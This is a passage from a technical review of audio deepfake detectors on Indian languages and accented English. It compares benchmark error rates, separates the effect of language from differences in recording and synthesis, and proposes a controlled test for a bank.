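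The amount of training data is a possible confounder, because a detector trained on fewer languages is also trained on fewer clips and speakers. AASIST did worst when trained on the Dravidian group, which has four languages, while the Indo-Aryan group has eight. Girish and colleagues do not report results for equal amounts of training data, so the size of the language effect is uncertain.

The results also depend heavily on the detector, and training on English does not always greatly increase errors on Indian speech. SATYAM's EER on Indian speech is 7.4% after training on English and 3.3% after training on Indian speech. The difference is 4 points, compared with 28 for AASIST.

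Phukan, Girish and colleagues (2026) built a similar dataset, SEA-CodecFake, for Hindi, Tamil, Thai, Indonesian, Malay and Vietnamese in *Bridging the SEA Gap*. They included Hindi and Tamil following an earlier benchmark, which chose them partly because they have speakers in Singapore and Malaysia. An AASIST detector trained on English and Chinese codec-made speech had an EER of 6.8% on those two languages and 28.1% on the six new ones. They pooled the six languages and gave no separate result for Hindi or Tamil, and the pooling itself may have raised the EER.

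### English can be difficult too

The earlier benchmark, *SEA-Spoof* (2025), covers the same six languages but uses complete speech generators, 10 of them open-source and 4 commercial (from HeyGen, ElevenLabs, MiniMax and OpenAI). The synthetic speech is generated from transcripts of the real recordings, so both have the same words, though not always the same speaker or recording conditions. The real Hindi and Tamil speech comes from Mozilla Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' recordings, and from a speech corpus for Indian languages, which makes the benchmark a useful check on results that rely on IndicSUPERB.

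It also gives results for ASVspoof 5, a newer English dataset. AASIST, trained on ASVspoof 2019, had an EER of 43.3% on the six Asian languages and 35.5% on ASVspoof 5. Its EER on the older English benchmark is 0.83%, so newer generators and recordings greatly increased the error rate even without a change of language. AASIST3, trained on several datasets, including a multilingual one, had an EER of 33.9% on the Asian languages and 34.0% on ASVspoof 5. It shows no language gap, but error rates this high would make it a poor safeguard in any of these languages.

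The third detector, MoLEx, adapts a self-supervised speech model, WavLM, to the task with a set of small networks. Its EER was 1.25% on ASVspoof 5 and 43.8% on SEA-Spoof. This difference is much larger than for the other two detectors, but MoLEx's training data included ASVspoof 5, so the English test, unlike the Asian one, resembled its training data in recordings and scoring conditions.

For speech from the commercial generators, MoLEx had an EER of 64.5% in Hindi and 68.6% in Tamil. The lowest EER of the six languages was 48.5%, in Vietnamese. The type of generator again had a large effect. Over all six languages, the EER was 61.4% for commercial generators and 35.8% for open-source ones, and both tests used the same bona fide clips. *SEA-Spoof* has no English clips from those commercial systems. MoLEx might have failed on English speech from ElevenLabs as well, so the Hindi and Tamil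 figures do not show whether it does worse in those languages than in English.

### Newer detectors and training on Indian speech

Fine-tuning MoLEx on SEA-Spoof reduced its EER on the commercial clips to 0.06% in Hindi and 0.08% in Tamil. Based on the average clip length, the test set has roughly 1,400 commercial clips in Hindi and 1,100 in Tamil, so both EERs correspond to about one missed clip. *SEA-Spoof* describes Tamil as one of the hardest languages after fine-tuning, but these figures do not support that, and only Malay's EER, at 1.35%, stands out.

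The test behind these near-perfect results used the same generators and real-speech collections as the fine-tuning data. MoLEx could have learned to recognize traces of those 14 generators, or differences in sound between the synthetic clips and the volunteers' recordings, without learning much about Hindi. It may therefore miss fraudulent speech made with a different generator. The fine-tuning also raised MoLEx's EER on ASVspoof 5 from 1.25% to 5.6%, so a bank that used the fine-tuned version for Hindi callers could make more errors on English callers.

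In SEA-CodecFake, the improvement was smaller. Adding the six languages to AASIST's training data lowered its EER on them from 28.1% to 15.7%, while its EER on English and Chinese rose from 6.8% to 8.2%. Phukan and colleagues got much better results by also changing the detector. Their system, GARUDA, combines features from Whisper, which mainly capture what a person says, with features from a speaker recognition network, which capture more of how the voice sounds. A small language model with half a billion parameters uses both to classify speech as real or fake. GARUDA's EER was 2.8% after they fine-tuned the language model, and 3.2% on codecs absent from training.

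SATYAM has a similar design. It takes one set of features from Whisper and another from TRILLsson, a network for non-verbal aspects of speech, such as emotion and speaking style. Small trainable layers resize both sets to match and map them into hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that suits data with a tree-like hierarchy. Training then reduces the Bhattacharyya distance between them. For two distributions p and q, this distance is −log ∫ √(p(h) q(h)) dh, which is zero if they are identical and grows as their overlap shrinks. SATYAM combines the aligned features and aligns the result in the same way with a text prompt, "Analyze the speech for unnatural artifacts". A 7-billion-parameter language model then gives a one-word answer.

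Aligning the features seems to matter. Joining them without alignment gave an EER of 7.9% on Indian speech. Aligning them in ordinary flat space lowered it to 5.4%, and in hyperbolic space to 3.3%. SATYAM's EER ranged from 2.3% in Hindi to 4.1% in Tamil, with Marathi at 2.5%. These are the most even results for Indian languages in any of the benchmarks, but Girish and colleagues give no confidence intervals for them, and all 12 languages were in the training data.

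SATYAM may be too slow for live calls. It took an average of 8.2 seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, while GARUDA took 1.2 seconds. Both systems also learned to label codec-processed real speech as fake, so they might flag many genuine customers if the bank's calls pass through a neural codec.

A commercial detector has caught far more of these clips than AASIST and RawNet2. Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, ran their company's detector on all 741,594 IndicSynth clips in Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Telugu, and it missed 17. They did not fine-tune it for the benchmark. Because they used its own verdicts, the result is a false negative rate at a fixed threshold, which the bank would want to know.

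The IndicSynth results include no false positive rate because the dataset contains only synthetic speech. Selvarajan and colleagues chose not to add real speech from elsewhere, since differences in recording and format could have distorted the comparison. The detector is unlikely to have flagged speech indiscriminately, because it flagged only 0.42% of the real speech in SpeechFake, a collection in 13 languages. But the SpeechFake test lists contain no Hindi, and a low false positive rate in other languages does not guarantee one for Hindi or Tamil callers.

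### Asking audio language models directly

Audio language models are chatbots that accept sound as well as text. Girish and colleagues asked seven of them whether each clip was real or fake, without training them for the task. On Indian speech, the models' equal error rates (EERs) ranged from 88.6% to 98.3% and their accuracies from 3% to 13%, which Girish and colleagues consider consistently poor.

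The figures are too bad for that to be the whole explanation. Pengi has the highest EER, but reversing its scores would lower it to 1.7%, below SATYAM's 3.3%. Pengi had no pretraining aimed at speech, so it is hard to believe that it could separate real from codec-made speech better than a detector built for that purpose, yet mislabel almost every clip.

A scoring mistake is more likely, such as swapped labels or scores read backwards. It is also unclear how to get an EER from one-word answers, since the measure needs a graded score for each clip, such as the probability of the word "fake". Phukan and colleagues report the same pattern for five models on SEA-CodecFake, with EERs between 91.5% and 94.7%.

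Even if the figures are right, they are weak evidence about language, because the seven models had EERs between 81% and 95% on the English clips of CodecFake. A sensible first step for anyone considering such a model for Marathi calls is to check its raw answers on a few real and synthetic clips with known labels.

### Languages with little or no evidence

*IndicFake Meets SAFARI-LLM* (Ranjan, Vatsa and Singh, 2025) covers more Indian languages than the other benchmarks here. Its dataset, IndicFake, has 4.2 million clips (7,350 hours) in English and 17 Indian languages. These include languages from the Sino-Tibetan family, to which Manipuri belongs. IndicSUPERB and everything built on it lack Sino-Tibetan languages. The paper's detector, SAFARI-LLM, combines features from Whisper and m-HuBERT, a multilingual self-supervised speech model, and passes them to a fine-tuned language model with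 7 billion parameters.

The project page for *IndicFake Meets SAFARI-LLM* lists the questions that would matter most to the bank, including whether a detector works on languages and language families absent from its training data. Ranjan and colleagues report that SAFARI-LLM outperformed 14 other detectors. But the two accuracies they highlight, 94.2% and 84.5%, are for a detector trained on English and tested on Japanese and Chinese speech from other datasets. They do not measure how often it would flag a real Marathi or Manipuri speaker, and they cannot be compared with the EERs above because they are accuracies.

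Two other datasets include Indian speakers but do not provide the missing benchmark results for Indian languages. *MLADDC* (Shah, 2024) includes six Indian languages, but its baseline EER of 40.9% is for a separate set of 14 languages from outside India. *IndieFake Dataset* (Kumar, Verma and More, 2025) contains real and synthetic speech from 50 Indian speakers, but the speech is in English, so it tests accent.

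For Marathi, the bank has EERs from IndicSynth and Indic-CodecFake, both with real speech from IndicSUPERB. None of the detector results above apply directly to Santali, which is Austro-Asiatic. The bank could use SATYAM's results on unfamiliar language families as a rough guide, but those cover only transfer between Indo-Aryan and Dravidian languages.

### What each benchmark can show

| Benchmark | What its results can show | What they cannot show |
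|---|---|---|
| IndicSynth, from Sharma and colleagues | Three older English-trained detectors fail on cloned voices in 12 languages, and the generator strongly affects how badly | Whether they would do better on English clips from the same generators, or how many real callers they would flag at a fixed threshold |
| Indic-CodecFake, from Girish and colleagues | How well detectors transfer between English and Indian speech, and between Indian language families, with codec-made clips | Performance on text-to-speech or voice conversion, or a language effect separate from the amount of training data |
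| SEA-CodecFake, from Phukan and colleagues | Training on six Asian languages, including Hindi and Tamil, reduces errors on them as a group | Results for Hindi or Tamil alone |
| *SEA-Spoof* | MoLEx fails on commercial Hindi and Tamil clips before fine-tuning and catches nearly all of them afterwards | Performance on generators left out of the fine-tuning data, or a gap from English with the same generators |
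| IndicFake, from Ranjan and colleagues | How detectors compare across 17 Indian languages, including Sino-Tibetan ones | Error rates for Indian speakers from its highlighted accuracies, which are for Japanese and Chinese |

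## Telling a language effect from differences in recording and synthesis

Suppose the bank in Pune tests its detector on two collections of real speech, and the detector flags 20% of the Marathi clips as synthetic but only 2% of the Hindi ones. The sounds of Marathi may be causing the errors, but if volunteers recorded the Marathi on cheap phones and narrators recorded the Hindi in a studio, the phones could account for most of the gap. More Marathi training data would help if the sounds are the cause, but if the phones are, training on phone recordings in any language might be enough.

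### What each explanation predicts

A gap can come from the sounds of the language, the quality of the generators, the recording conditions, the speakers in the test, or a combination of these. The table lists the errors to expect from each cause at a fixed threshold.

| Cause | Errors to expect | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds of the language | More errors on real speech, synthetic speech or both, rising with distance from the training languages | The gap disappears when the same people speak both languages on the same phones |
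| Quality of the generators | A different false negative rate but the same false positive rate | The gap also appears in real speech |
| Microphones, noise and compression | Mainly a different false positive rate, which changes with the collection of recordings | The gap remains when both languages come from the same phones and line |
| Speakers | Errors concentrated in a few voices | The gap remains with a large new group of speakers |

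A higher EER for Marathi is compatible with every explanation in the table, because the EER combines errors on real and synthetic speech. Most of the experiments below report only EERs, so any evidence that separates the causes has to come from how the experiments were designed.

### How large the other effects can be

A change of generator can produce a gap as large as many in the Indian benchmarks. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *SpeechFake*, trained and tested AASIST on only English and Chinese clips. After training on clips from text-to-speech systems, its EER was 0.4% on other text-to-speech clips, 16.9% on cloned and converted voices, and 25.7% on real speech that a vocoder had rebuilt. When they trained it on the vocoder clips instead, its EER on cloned and converted voices was 41.6%.

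Speakers mattered much less in another of their experiments. AASIST had an EER of 0.06% when the training data included every speaker in the test and 0.43% when it included none of them. All the synthetic clips came from one generator, though, and the detector made almost no errors, so unfamiliar speakers might matter more in a harder test.

Detector performance can vary about as much with audio quality as with language. In *DeepFense*, El Kheir, Das and colleagues (2026) automatically estimated the perceived quality of each clip, then measured how unevenly detectors performed across quality bands and across languages, using an index where 0 means equal performance. For a detector built on the self-supervised model Wav2Vec2, the index was 0.19 for quality and 0.21 for language after training on ASVspoof 2019, and 0.26 for quality and 0.20 for language after training on CodecFake. The quality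 estimates include synthetic clips, so they partly reflect the generators and not only the microphones.

*XMAD-Bench* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with 669 hours of audio, uses different speakers, generators and audio sources for training and testing. Detectors that were almost perfect on familiar material sometimes did little better than guessing on the new material. Most comparisons between English and Indian speech also change the speakers, generators and audio sources.

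### Error rates and the distance between languages

If the sounds of a language affect detection, a detector should do worse on languages further from its training language. *Language Orthogonalization for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Um and Kim, 2026) found this pattern in the SEA-Spoof recordings of Hindi, Tamil, Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Malay.

The study used six self-supervised speech models with their weights unchanged. Each model converted a clip into 2,048 numbers, which a logistic regression used to classify the clip as real or synthetic. A separate language-identification network converted each clip into 256 numbers, which are similar for clips in similar languages. The study measured the distance between two languages as the cosine distance between their average outputs from this network. Equal error rates rose with this distance for all six speech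 models.

The table gives the EERs, in percent, for detectors trained on one language and tested on another. The number before each arrow is the EER with ordinary features, and the number after it is the EER when Kim and colleagues had subtracted a language component from the features. The next part explains this method.

| Speech model | Both languages in the same region | Maritime and mainland Southeast Asia | South and Southeast Asia |
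|---|---|---|---|
| MMS | 2.9 → 2.9 | 3.5 → 3.7 | 10.5 → 8.6 |
| XLS-R | 3.3 → 4.1 | 3.8 → 3.4 | 11.7 → 9.2 |
| mHuBERT | 9.7 → 8.3 | 9.6 → 10.4 | 15.2 → 15.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 12.5 → 11.5 | 12.1 → 11.8 | 19.0 → 17.4 |
| HuBERT | 7.9 → 7.7 | 10.4 → 9.7 | 20.4 → 18.3 |
| WavLM | 8.1 → 6.5 | 8.2 → 7.5 | 17.6 → 15.8 |

With XLS-R, the EER was 3.3% between languages of the same region and 11.7% between South and Southeast Asia. Nearly all of the increase comes at the boundary between the two regions, rather than gradually with language distance. Moving between Malay or Indonesian and Thai or Vietnamese, which belong to different language families, raised the EER by only half a percentage point. Hindi and Tamil also come from different families, but they count as the same region here.

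The recordings also change at that boundary. Some of SEA-Spoof's real Hindi and Tamil speech comes from a corpus of Indian languages, which is unlikely to be the source of its Thai or Malay speech. Kim and colleagues don't report matching recording conditions or generators across languages, so differences in both may contribute to the 8-point increase.

The same uncertainty applies to their results for training on two languages. XLS-R had an EER of 10.8% on the remaining four languages when both training languages came from one region, and 9.7% when one came from maritime and the other from mainland Southeast Asia. With one South Asian and one Southeast Asian language, the EER was 3.0%. Training on data from both South Asia and Southeast Asia clearly helps, but it gives the detector a wider range of both recordings and sounds.

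### Subtracting language from the features

Kim and colleagues call their method language orthogonalization. It estimates how much of a clip's features the language embedding can predict and removes that part. Let x be a clip's 2,048 features and g its 256 language numbers, both written as rows. The method stacks the rows for all bona fide training clips into two matrices, X and G, and finds the matrix W that minimises

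‖X − GW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first term is the error in predicting the features from the language numbers. The second penalises large weights, which stops W from fitting accidental patterns in the training clips, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is ridge regression, and it has an exact solution:

W* = (GᵀG + λI)⁻¹GᵀX

For every clip, real or synthetic, the method then replaces x with

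x − gW*

and trains the classifier on what remains. Kim and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and found that results changed little for values between 0 and 1. They estimated W* from bona fide speech alone so that it would not learn to remove the traces of synthesis. The method needs no training clips in the new language, because the language identification network can compute g for a Marathi clip as easily as for a Hindi one.

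Orthogonalization reduced the average EER across the six speech models on unseen languages from 4.1% to 3.7% when the detector had trained on the other five languages, and from 14.7% to 12.4% when it had trained on only one. Some of the largest gains were for XLS-R after training on two languages. When the two languages came from the same region, its EER fell from 10.8% to 6.4%.

The method made 3 of the 18 results in the table worse, including XLS-R within a region, where the EER rose from 3.3% to 4.1%. Kim and colleagues point out that there was little room for improvement between close languages. Another possible reason is that the detector was trained on only one language in this test. The language numbers then vary only with differences within that language, such as accent or voice, so subtracting whatever they predict could remove useful information.

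Orthogonalization may be more useful to a bank with a single threshold than the EERs in the table indicate. With every pair of languages weighted equally, the XLS-R EERs in the table average 7.9% before orthogonalization and 6.6% after it. For the same one-language training, Kim and colleagues report higher overall EERs of 11.6% before and 7.8% after. They probably pooled the five test languages before computing these, which raises the EER when languages need different thresholds. If so, orthogonalization cut the error added by pooling from 3.6 points to 1.1 by bringing the languages' thresholds closer together.

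The gains don't prove that language caused the original errors. The network computes the language numbers from the audio, so they may also carry information about the microphone or background noise. Subtracting them could then reduce the effect of recording conditions.

### Training on English and Chinese, testing on 46 languages

Huang and colleagues trained two detectors on English and Chinese clips and tested them on 46 languages, using only generators that were in the training data. One detector was AASIST, and the other fed features from XLS-R into AASIST. The real speech in every language came from Common Voice. The table gives some of the EERs, in percent, after 20 and 50 passes through the training data.

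| Detector | Passes | English | Chinese | Korean | Spanish | French | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 20 | 0.81 | 2.14 | 4.39 | 14.60 | 22.54 | 26.06 |
| AASIST | 50 | 0.60 | 3.48 | 3.46 | 3.74 | 9.70 | 20.25 |
| XLS-R with AASIST | 20 | 0.27 | 1.38 | 2.54 | 7.98 | 12.08 | 11.90 |
| XLS-R with AASIST | 50 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.98 |

AASIST's EER after the longer training was 20% in Hindi, compared with less than 1% in English. This is better evidence of a language effect than the IndicSynth results, because the generators were familiar. But the XLS-R detector's EER in Hindi fell from 11.9% to 1.0% just from further training on English and Chinese. The difficulty of Hindi therefore depended heavily on the detector and how long it was trained. Huang and colleagues attribute XLS-R's better results to its multilingual pretraining.

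The comparison isn't fully controlled. Only one of the six generators covers most of the languages, so the mix of generators and the synthetic voices vary by language. Common Voice volunteers also record on their own devices, which may differ between countries.

Huang and colleagues also found that training a detector in the language it is tested on does not guarantee good performance. On the English benchmark ASVspoof 2019, AASIST had an EER of 30.7% after training on their English data and 16.6% after training on their Chinese data. They suggest that generators and recording conditions also affected such results.

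### Conflicting conclusions in 2024

Studies from 2024 had already disagreed about how much language matters. *Towards Quantifying and Reducing Language Mismatch Effects in Cross-Lingual Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2024) tested detectors across English and Japanese and introduced a way to expand the training data to cover more languages, which improved cross-lingual performance by about 15%. Because the method could not remove the whole problem, the paper estimates that a change of language worsens performance by more than 15% in relative terms. That would raise an EER of 10% to at least 11.5%, a small increase compared with the gaps in the Indian benchmarks. The estimate assumes that the expansion helped only by reducing the language effect, but more varied training data could help for other reasons.

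*Are audio DeepFake detection models polyglots?* (Marek, Kawa and Syga, 2024) compared English-trained detectors with versions adapted to the test language or to another language, and found that performance varied considerably between languages. Marek's later summary, *Multilingual Audio DeepFake Detection*, reports that adapting a detector with data in the target language recovered much of the lost performance, while transfer from other languages was inconsistent. This is useful to the bank, but the improvement doesn't measure the effect of language alone, because the adaptation data may share generators and recording conditions with the test data as well as a language.

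In *Where are we in audio deepfake detection?*, Li, Chen and Wei (2024) concluded that the realism of synthetic speech mattered more than its language. They trained detectors on English and tested them on MLAAD, a collection of synthetic speech in 38 languages. Their best detector, built on a speech model pretrained on more than 143 languages, had an average EER of 1.0%, with 0.2% in Hindi and 4.2% in Bengali.

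The detector made the most errors on English, the only language in its training data. The paper lists an EER of 2.24% for English, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. Its accuracy on English was 77.6% at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, which implies an EER of 22.4%, and the published average is correct only with that figure. The same detector had an EER of 21.7% on English clips from OpenAI's speech generator.

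These results fit Li and colleagues' view that better generators are the main difficulty. But MLAAD's generators vary by language, and the dataset contains no real speech, so the bona fide clips had to come from elsewhere. The low EER in Hindi may just mean that the synthetic Hindi clips came from generators that were easy to detect.

### Comparing languages with the same generator

Borodin and colleagues compared languages while keeping the detector and generator the same. With Indic-TTS, a generator for Indian languages, the share of clips detected differed between Hindi and Odia by 59 percentage points for one detector and 75 for another. They present this as direct evidence that language itself affects detection.

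Surprisingly, across the whole collection, ten of the 11 detectors caught a larger share of clips in languages with little data than in all languages together, by 3 to 5 points. The first detector caught 71% of the Odia clips and none of the Hindi ones, even though Hindi has far more speakers and speech data. Another caught nearly all the Manipuri clips and 8% of the Hindi ones. The paper's text, however, describes several detectors as doing worse in languages with little data. The numbers fit the idea that generators produce less convincing speech in languages for which they had little training data.

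Borodin and colleagues used each generator's default voice for each language, so Hindi and Odia clips from the same generator could differ in speaker and in the quality of the recordings used to create each voice, as well as in language. The large differences in detector performance are a good reason to test each language separately, but they don't show that the sounds of Hindi are hard for detectors.

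### No fixed ranking of languages

If some languages were inherently difficult, different detectors should perform poorly on roughly the same ones. Three tests of European languages provide little evidence of this pattern.

El Kheir and colleagues tested detectors on 23 languages from MLAAD. When the detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019, EER varied across languages by at most 2 points for the one built on EAT, a model for general audio, and by 10 to 12 points for those built on Wav2Vec2. When they were trained on CodecFake, EER varied by 25 to 31 points for every detector. *DeepFense* describes German as the hardest language for all of the CodecFake-trained detectors, with EERs of 29% to 36%, but Irish was harder for the EAT detector, which had an EER of 43%. Detectors built on Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT had EERs of about 6% in Irish.

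The same project found that training data in the test language can be almost useless. Detectors trained on Mandarin speech from the ADD 2023 challenge had an average EER of 51% on Chinese tests, compared with 28% for those trained on CodecFake. El Kheir and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in synthesis methods. But the detectors also failed on the ADD 2023 test set itself, so the training or the labels may have been faulty. Detectors trained on Spanish speech had a lower average EER over all 13 test sets (25%) than those trained on ASVspoof 2019 (28%) or ASVspoof 5 (27%), although only one of the sets was Spanish.

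German was also the hardest language overall in a better-controlled test. *SCDF* (Staněk, Srna and colleagues, 2025) took real speech in Czech, English, French, German and Spanish from European Parliament recordings. It used the same four generators to clone the voices of five men and five women in each language. All five detectors used XLS-R features and were trained on English data.

| Training data | Classifier | Czech | German | English | Spanish | French |
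|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | AASIST | 5.3% | 10.0% | 7.2% | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | MHFA | 10.4% | 15.1% | 13.2% | 11.0% | 15.2% |
| ASVspoof 5 | AASIST | 13.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% | 14.1% | 13.5% |
| ASVspoof 5 | MHFA | 13.0% | 12.8% | 11.5% | 8.0% | 8.6% |
| ASVspoof 5 | SLS | 12.4% | 18.4% | 15.0% | 12.8% | 12.6% |

German had the highest EER for three of the five detectors. With the MHFA classifier, Czech was the easiest language after training on ASVspoof 2019 and the hardest after training on ASVspoof 5, although both training sets are in English. EERs varied less between languages than between generators. For AASIST trained on ASVspoof 5, they varied by 7.5 points between languages and 24 points between generators.

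Staněk and colleagues found significant differences between languages in the scores for synthetic clips but not for real ones. According to the predictions above, that points towards the generators. One of the four, F5-TTS, needed further training, and the team used different collections for Czech and for the other languages, so its quality may have varied. But each language had only 250 real clips, compared with 47,200 synthetic ones, so the study could have missed a moderate difference in false positives. The German result might also depend on which politicians were sampled, since there were only ten speakers per language.

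Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach (2026) recorded many more speakers for *BabelFake*, 496 in total, in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. They used one webcam procedure and the same set of voice cloning and video generators for all five languages. Detection was not consistently harder in any one language. German was the easiest language for one detector, Spanish for another and Italian for a third.

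Most of those detectors analyse video, either alone or with sound, so the result is only indirect evidence about phone calls. Spanish was the audio-only detector's best language after training on one dataset and its worst after training on another. Its scores were poor throughout, partly because many of the fake videos kept the person's real voice, so their audio contained nothing to detect. None of the three tests compared Indian languages with one another. Hindi was the hardest of the nine main languages for both fully trained detectors in *SpeechFake*. One detector's ranking of languages is therefore a poor guide to how another will do in Marathi.

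### A controlled test

Borodin and colleagues left real speech out of their collection because a detector might learn to tell apart two sources of recordings rather than real and synthetic speech. They argue that a valid test needs real recordings with comparable speakers, texts and channels. The bank could build such a test for Marathi and Hindi as follows.

1. Fix the version of the detector and its threshold before collecting any speech.
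2. Recruit people who speak both languages fluently, and record each of them in both on the same phone and over the bank's own line. This keeps the speaker and channel constant. English would be a less suitable second language for this test, because the speakers' accents could add errors of their own.
3. Make a matched pair for every real clip, by cloning the person's voice from a separate recording and generating the same words. Send the synthetic clip over the same line, and trim silences and set the volume in the same way for both. VietPrism, a Vietnamese benchmark that the section on regional dialects covers, also uses matched pairs.
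4. Use the same generators in both languages. If a generator needs extra training for Marathi, give it the same amount of similar speech in Hindi. Ask native speakers to rate the results, since a generator can still sound much better in one language than in the other.
5. Exclude any speaker whose voice was in the detector's training data, and include some generators that were not. Report familiar and unfamiliar generators separately.
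6. Compare the two languages within each speaker, then change one factor at a time.

For step 6, each speaker's difference is their false positive rate in Marathi minus their rate in Hindi. The language gap is the average of these differences over n speakers, and its 95% interval is roughly that average ± 1.96 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. With 200 speakers and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the interval extends about 2 percentage points either way. Using one difference per speaker also avoids treating many clips of one person as independent evidence.

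To find the effect of the phones, the bank would record the same people again in a studio. Suppose it gets these false positive rates:

| | Studio | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 2% | 15% |
| Marathi | 6% | 20% |

The 18-point gap from the start of this section is between studio Hindi and phone Marathi. Moving the Hindi speakers from the studio to the phone adds 13 points, and switching from Hindi to Marathi on the phone adds the other 5. Changing the language first would give 4 points for language and 14 for the phone, because phone audio reduces the detector's performance slightly more in Marathi than in Hindi. The 5-point figure matters for the bank, since its customers call by phone. Most of the improvement would have to come from making the detector work better on phone audio in both languages.

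Evaluators should also compare false negative rates separately for each generator. If the detector misses more Marathi than Hindi clones from one generator but not from the others, that generator is the likely cause. Passing real recordings through a neural codec is another useful check, because the codec rebuilds the recorded speech without relying on Marathi spelling or pronunciation rules. If the gap remains with these clips, poor pronunciation by the generators can't explain it, although a codec trained mostly on English might still rebuild Marathi sounds less accurately.

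## Indian and other accents in English

A customer in Pune may prefer to talk to her bank in English. Her call then counts as English in any table of results by language, and a test set translated into Marathi does not cover it. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, for example, reports a single EER of 0.44% for English and 275 false alarms on English speech, which could be spread evenly across accents or concentrated in one.

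Accent can strongly affect a speech model even when every word is English. *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification* (2026) tested a network that identifies the language of a clip. The network correctly identified only 14% of clips in Svarah, a collection of Indian-accented English, compared with 93% in another collection of non-native speech. It often mislabelled Hindi-accented English as Punjabi or Telugu. *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers* (2025) found the same confusion in a different network. When that network misidentified Dutch-accented English, it labelled the clip as Dutch 83% of the time.

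Many synthetic speech detectors use features from self-supervised models similar to these networks, so accent could plausibly affect the detectors' scores too. A bank that chose its threshold by automatically identifying the caller's language might also apply its Punjabi threshold to a call in English.

### False positive rates by accent

*FairSSD* (Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed accent test of detectors, though it is now old. It tested six detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019. The real speech came from English recordings in Common Voice by speakers in their twenties, with 8,100 clips per accent for men and 4,900 for women. Every group shared the same synthetic clips, from ASVspoof 2019, so any difference between groups comes from the real speech.

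Yadav and colleagues set each detector's threshold where its two error rates were equal on ASVspoof 2019. The table gives results for Wav2Vec2-AASIST, which had the lowest equal error rate (EER) on that benchmark, 0.23%.

| Accent | Women, false positive rate | Women, EER | Men, false positive rate | Men, EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian | 21.5% | 2.3% | 27.4% | 3.6% |
| US | 29.3% | 3.6% | 27.1% | 3.8% |
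| British | 33.9% | 5.5% | 26.8% | 4.0% |
| Australian | 61.5% | 4.7% | 21.8% | 2.5% |
| South Asian | 73.8% | 18.6% | 55.1% | 7.3% |

The detector flagged South Asian women 52 percentage points more often than Canadian women, and South Asian men 33 points more often than Australian men, but it did badly with every accent. At a threshold that flagged 0.23% of real speech on the benchmark, it flagged 27% of the clips from American men, so the move to Common Voice recordings had already shifted the scores substantially.

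For men, most of the accent gap also looks like a threshold shift, since the EERs for South Asian and Australian men are only 4.8 points apart. For South Asian women, the detector is also worse at separating real from synthetic speech. Even at the threshold that equalizes its two error rates for that group, it would flag nearly one real clip in five as synthetic.

Yadav and colleagues also tried a threshold that missed 8% of the synthetic clips in ASVspoof 2019. This reduced the gap to 5.9 points for men and 26.6 for women. But the detector still flagged South Asian men about seven times as often as Australian men (6.8% against 1.0%), and a bank using this threshold would let many more fakes through.

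Three of the other detectors, TSSDNet, Spec-ResNet and LFCC-GMMs, had small accent gaps because they flagged between 95% and 100% of the real clips in every group.

*FairSSD* concludes that most of the detectors unfairly target South Asian and Australian accents. The evidence for South Asian accents comes mainly from Wav2Vec2-AASIST. PS3DT, a detector that works on spectrograms, flagged real speech as synthetic 25 percentage points more often for South Asian women than for Canadian women, but its highest rates were for Australian women and British men. Two detectors flagged South Asian men more often than any other group of men, but the margin was less than 0.1 points. The paper also describes the detectors as most accurate for American speakers, but its tables do not support this. Americans had the lowest false positive rate in only one of ten comparisons by detector and sex, and the margin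 was 0.02 points. These comparisons exclude LFCC-GMMs, which flagged everyone.

### What an accent label covers

Common Voice volunteers choose their own accent labels and record on their own devices. If the South Asian volunteers tended to have noisier rooms or cheaper microphones, part of the gap would come from the recordings. *FairSSD* has no test that separates the effect of accent from that of recording conditions.

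Yadav and colleagues drew each sample five times and got nearly identical results, which they take as a sign that the errors depend on demographics rather than clip content. But all five samples came from the same pool of volunteers, so the agreement shows little about the error rates for a new group of South Asian speakers. The paper's description of its test sets gives the number of clips but not the number of speakers. If the 4,900 clips from South Asian women came from 50 speakers, with the correlation of 0.1 used earlier, the false positive rate would be uncertain by about 4 points either way. Chance would be unlikely to explain a 52-point gap, but it could explain many of the smaller ones.

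The label "South Asian" could cover both a Marathi speaker from Pune and a Tamil speaker from Colombo, whose first languages belong to different families. Other studies sort speakers by country of birth, which can also mislead. Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *It's not a representation of me*, sorted recordings from the Speech Accent Archive this way, and point out that many of the archive's speakers are immigrants whose accents may have changed.

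A measure of accent strength could supplement the label. *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion* measures it with the speech recogniser Whisper, which assigns a probability to the words in each recording. A lower probability gives a higher score, and the average score was 1.80 for the Indian-accented clips and 0.90 for native English. Background noise could also raise the score, so a tester would still need comparable recordings.

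An accent test also needs more people than a language test. A bilingual person can record both Marathi and Hindi, but few people can speak English naturally in two accents, so the tester has to compare different speakers. If false positive rates vary between speakers with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, testing 200 people per accent would measure the gap between two accents to within about 3 percentage points.

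A test that compares accents can at least have every speaker read the same words. *Analyzing the Impact of Accent on English Speech* (2025) describes L2-ARCTIC, in which speakers from six first-language groups, including Hindi, read sentences that native English speakers had read for an earlier collection. L2-ARCTIC has only four Hindi speakers, so it could be a model for a larger test but not replace one.

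### Cloned Indian speakers of English

Kumar and colleagues' IndieFake dataset has 27 hours of English from 50 Indian speakers, 38 men and 12 women. The real clips come from YouTube videos of public figures and ordinary people. The team cloned most of the voices with commercial systems, including ElevenLabs, Amazon Polly and Play.ht. Some cloned clips use the speaker's own words, while others use another person's words or an invented text, such as a lecture on astrophysics in an actor's voice.

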